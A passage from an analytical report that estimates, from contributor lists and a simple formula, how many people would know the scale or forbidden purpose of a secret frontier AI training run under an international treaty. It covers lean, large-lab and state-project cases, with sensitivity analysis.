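| *s* | 0.25 to 1 | Assumed, with some guidance from lists of roles | Finding the roles that see the full scale of a run |
| *m* | 20 | Assumed | Judging who must also know the purpose |
| *v* | 10 | Assumed | Adding the data annotators and other contractors |

With turnover, 270 × (1 + 0.1 × 1.5) ≈ 310 technical people work on the project at some point. If a quarter of them know its scale, that is 78 people, and the 30 managers and outsiders bring the total to about 110. If all of them know, the total is about 340.

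The threefold gap between those results comes entirely from *s*, which nobody has measured, though lists of roles give some idea of it. Of the 287 people OpenAI credited for GPT-4, 68 (24%) were in pretraining groups, and the 42 most likely to know the scale made up 15%. For K2-Horizon, the share in pretraining methods and infrastructure was 19%. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* points to a higher figure. SK Telecom lists 18 model engineers, 20 data engineers and two people who ran the computing cluster. If the model engineers and the cluster staff knew the scale and the data engineers didn't, *s* was 50%.

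So 25% is a reasonable value of *s* for a lab where people know only what they learn from their own work. At a lab as open as the one Liang described, *s* could be close to 100%. The calculations below use a central value of 50% for companies, which is a guess.

### DeepSeek's list three to five months later

The value of *T* should be used with caution. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a smaller model that DeepSeek released in September, credits 465 people in research and engineering and 126 in business and compliance. The research and engineering list had grown by 72% since V4, which came out three to five months earlier.

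A compact model can't have needed 195 more technical people than the much larger one before it. Part of the growth may reflect new kinds of work, since V4.1-Flash handles images, DeepSeek tested it with its own agent software, and the last stage of post-training used more than 40 separate teacher models. But about 240 of the 260 people still at DeepSeek when V4 came out are also on the new technical list, which makes it more likely that the lists reflect who worked at the company more than who worked on the run.

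Putting 465 into the formula gives about 160 people if a quarter know and 560 if all do. The lower figure of 270 is still better for V4, because a company with that many technical names finished a run of nearly 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector looking at DeepSeek today should start from 465.

The new list also allows a rough check on attrition. Of the 260 people, seven now have the star that marks a departure, eight are missing, and six have moved to business and compliance but still know what they knew before. Seven departures in that time would be 6% to 11% a year, which fits *a* = 0.1. If the eight missing people had all left too, the rate would be 14% to 23%, though some of them may be listed under another form of their name.

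### A large Western lab

For OpenAI, the central estimate of the number of people working on a main model at one time was 415, with a range of about 230 to 680. Roughly 15% of OpenAI's technical staff leave each year. At that rate, about 510 people would fill those 415 places over a year and a half.

That could easily be too low, since *a* leaves out people who move to other projects inside the company. Meta listed 533 people for Llama 3, against a concurrent team of about 320, a ratio of 1.67. Matching that ratio over 1.5 years would require an *a* of about 0.45. There are no figures for internal moves at OpenAI, so the central case leaves them out and the sensitivity test includes them.

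The other two inputs are guesses. OpenAI has credited eight executives on one model and six people in contracting and finance on another. Adding lawyers, board members and security staff might bring *m* to 30. The case uses 40 for *v*, which covers cloud engineers, data centre operators and a few managers at data vendors.

### A state project that relies on AI agents

A government project aiming just above the treaty's limit could be much smaller. With agents, a team like DeepSeek-V2's might shrink to about 40 people, and two recent Korean runs above 10²⁴ FLOP suggest the same number. SK Telecom credits 40 technical people for A.X K2. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* lists 52 people, 40 at Upstage and 12 at universities, three of them in the United States. A secret project is very unlikely to include American academics, so 40 is a reasonable value for *T*.

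The Korean teams probably used agents already, so the figure of 40 should not be halved again. It may be slightly low, because SK Telecom's partners also contributed and their staff may not be on the list.

Agents also raise *s*. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up, and those jobs reveal how large a run is. In a team where agents do much of the routine work, 80% of the remaining people might know the scale, with a plausible range of 50% to 100%.

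The state would add officials to approve the money, find the chips and keep the project hidden. There is no record from which to count them. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that drew on war games and its writers' experience at OpenAI, imagines a few dozen American officials knowing the full abilities of a secret model. *m* = 40 is consistent with that figure, though it is a guess in a work of fiction. The estimate for *v* draws on the Swiss model Apertus, which involved at least 20 people from the computing centre and its suppliers. The estimate uses 5% attrition, the low end of the range for AI labs, because a state project would probably lose fewer people.

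If the government wanted a frontier model instead, it would probably take over a company's team. With DeepSeek's 465 people and this case's values for attrition, officials and outsiders, about 185 people would know the scale if *s* is a quarter, and about 560 if *s* is 1.

### From scale to purpose

The same formula gives the number of people who also know the purpose, including that the run is forbidden, but *s* and *v* have to change.

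The lowest plausible value of *s* for a company is the share who lead the work. Of the 287 people named for GPT-4, 18 (6%) were pretraining leads. The central value of 15% assumes that everyone in the GPT-4 roles most likely to know the run's scale also works out that it has no permission, for example because no inspectors come. The high value of 50% would require staff to talk freely or to be able to check what the company has declared. All three shares are a little too low if the 287 names include people outside research and engineering.

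In a team of 40, 6% would be two or three people, too few to lead the project. The state case therefore uses 10%, 40% and 100%. A project with the thorough secrecy that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns of would be near the bottom of the range.

Outsiders are assumed not to know that the run is forbidden, so *v* is zero. Managers and officials are all assumed to know.

| Input | Lean team | Large Western lab | State project with agents |
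|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 270 | 415 | 40 |
| *a* | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| *t* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| *m* | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| *v* for scale | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| *s* for scale | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.8, 1 |
| *s* for purpose | 0.06, 0.15, 0.5 | 0.06, 0.15, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4, 1 |

The results, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Case | What people know | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
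| Lean team | Scale | 110 | 190 | 340 |
| Lean team | Purpose | 40 | 70 | 180 |
| Large Western lab | Scale | 200 | 320 | 580 |
| Large Western lab | Purpose | 60 | 110 | 280 |
| State project with agents | Scale | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| State project with agents | Purpose | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The state project's range is misleadingly narrow because the table varies only *s*, while most of the people who know about that project are officials and outsiders, whose numbers are guesses. The ranges for the two companies also leave out errors in *T*.

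These figures estimate how many people know about the run. The chance that one of them reports it depends on loyalty, fear and opportunity, which none of the six inputs measures.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the central estimates for scale (185 for the lean team and 94 for the state project, before rounding) and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Range tried | Lean team | State project |
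|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.25 to 1 | 108–341 | 71–103 |
| *T* | 150 to 465 (lean), 20 to 100 (state) | 116–297 | 77–146 |
| *v* | 0 to 100 | 175–275 | 74–174 |
| *m* | 5 to 100 | 170–265 | 59–154 |
| *a* | 0 to 0.45 | 165–256 | 92–114 |
| *t* | 0.5 to 5 years | 172–233 | 93–100 |

For the lean team, uncertainty in *s* matters most, followed by uncertainty in *T*. The two are multiplied together, so the same percentage error in either has the same effect. But the plausible values of *s* differ by a factor of four, while DeepSeek publishes names that anyone can count. Better evidence on who knows the scale would therefore improve the estimate more than another contributor list would. Surveying staff at one willing lab would probably halve the range.

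In the state project, officials and outsiders add more to the total than researchers do. Technical staff make up about 34 of the 94 people, so a 10% error in *T* changes the total by less than 4%, compared with about 8% for the lean team. Using agents to shrink the team further would also do little to reduce the total, because 60 people would know even if there were no technical staff.

Attrition has little effect at ordinary rates, since each extra percentage point adds only about two people to the lean team's total. It becomes important if people move on and off the project as often as Meta's list suggests.

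The inputs rank in a similar order by their effect on the estimate of how many people know the purpose. The lean team's central estimate is 67 before rounding. Varying *s* from 0.06 to 0.5 gives estimates between 39 and 175, and varying *T* from 150 to 465 gives estimates between 46 and 100.

### Against the published estimates

"Hundreds" is about right for the number of people who would know the scale of a run at a company. For the number who would know its purpose, the central estimates in the company cases are 70 and 110, and "hundreds" holds only in the less secretive versions of those cases. "Hundreds" is too high for the state project.

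The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Scher and colleagues used "hundreds" for the people critical to frontier development across the whole industry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses "hundreds" for the people involved in large-scale development at a developer, which is closer to *T*.

The estimate is below a thousand people in all three cases. The larger published figures count the wider population that teams are drawn from. Scher and colleagues estimate 5,000 technical staff across eight named developers. If they were spread evenly, each developer would have about 625, which is higher than both company values of *T*, but not vastly higher. "Thousands or tens of thousands" refers to everyone with the skills to contribute, most of whom would never hear of a particular secret run.

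A treaty would also shrink that population. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If the number of people fell in proportion, 50 to 500 of the 5,000 would still be at work. At the low end, one state project with 40 technical staff would account for most of them. Inspectors who tracked former lab employees would have a good chance of noticing that some had disappeared from public work.

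### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

Most mistakes make the result too large:

- The total for one run is in the thousands. The likeliest cause is using every name on a list for *T*. With Gemini 2.5's 3,295 names, the lean team's other inputs and *s* = 1, the formula gives about 3,800 people. For V4.1-Flash, including business staff would add 145.
- *T* is the sum of several headings or several lists. Han and colleagues list seven people under all three data headings for K2-Horizon. DeepSeek's technical lists for V4 and V4.1-Flash have 735 entries between them but only about 490 different people.
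- Leavers count twice. Ten of the 270 people on the V4 list had already left, and the formula then adds leavers again through *a* × *t*. Starting from the 260 who remained lowers the highest result for the lean team from 341 to 329. The same problem arises with A.X K2, where five of the 40 technical people had changed affiliation since doing the work.
- *v* is a supplier's whole workforce. Scher and colleagues give 84,000 employees for the chip manufacturer TSMC and 36,000 for Nvidia. Hardly any of them could know what one customer did with its chips.
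- The same outsiders are in both *T* and *v*. The 12 academics on Upstage's list are an example.
- More people know the purpose than the scale. That is impossible by definition, so the two calculations must have used different teams.

Some mistakes make the estimate too low. People who leave can be missing from later lists. None of the ten people starred as having left on the V4 list appears on the V4.1-Flash list. Two other people first appear on the V4.1-Flash list already starred, so they may have joined and left between the two reports. A count based only on the V4.1-Flash list would miss the first ten, and one based only on the V4 list would miss the other two.

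A total below about 20 should also raise doubts, because it would leave almost no room for the officials who ordered the run, the people who paid for it and the engineers who kept the chips working.

All three cases exclude the builders and electricians at a secret data centre, although they could report an undeclared site. More people could therefore give inspectors a useful lead than the table of results shows.
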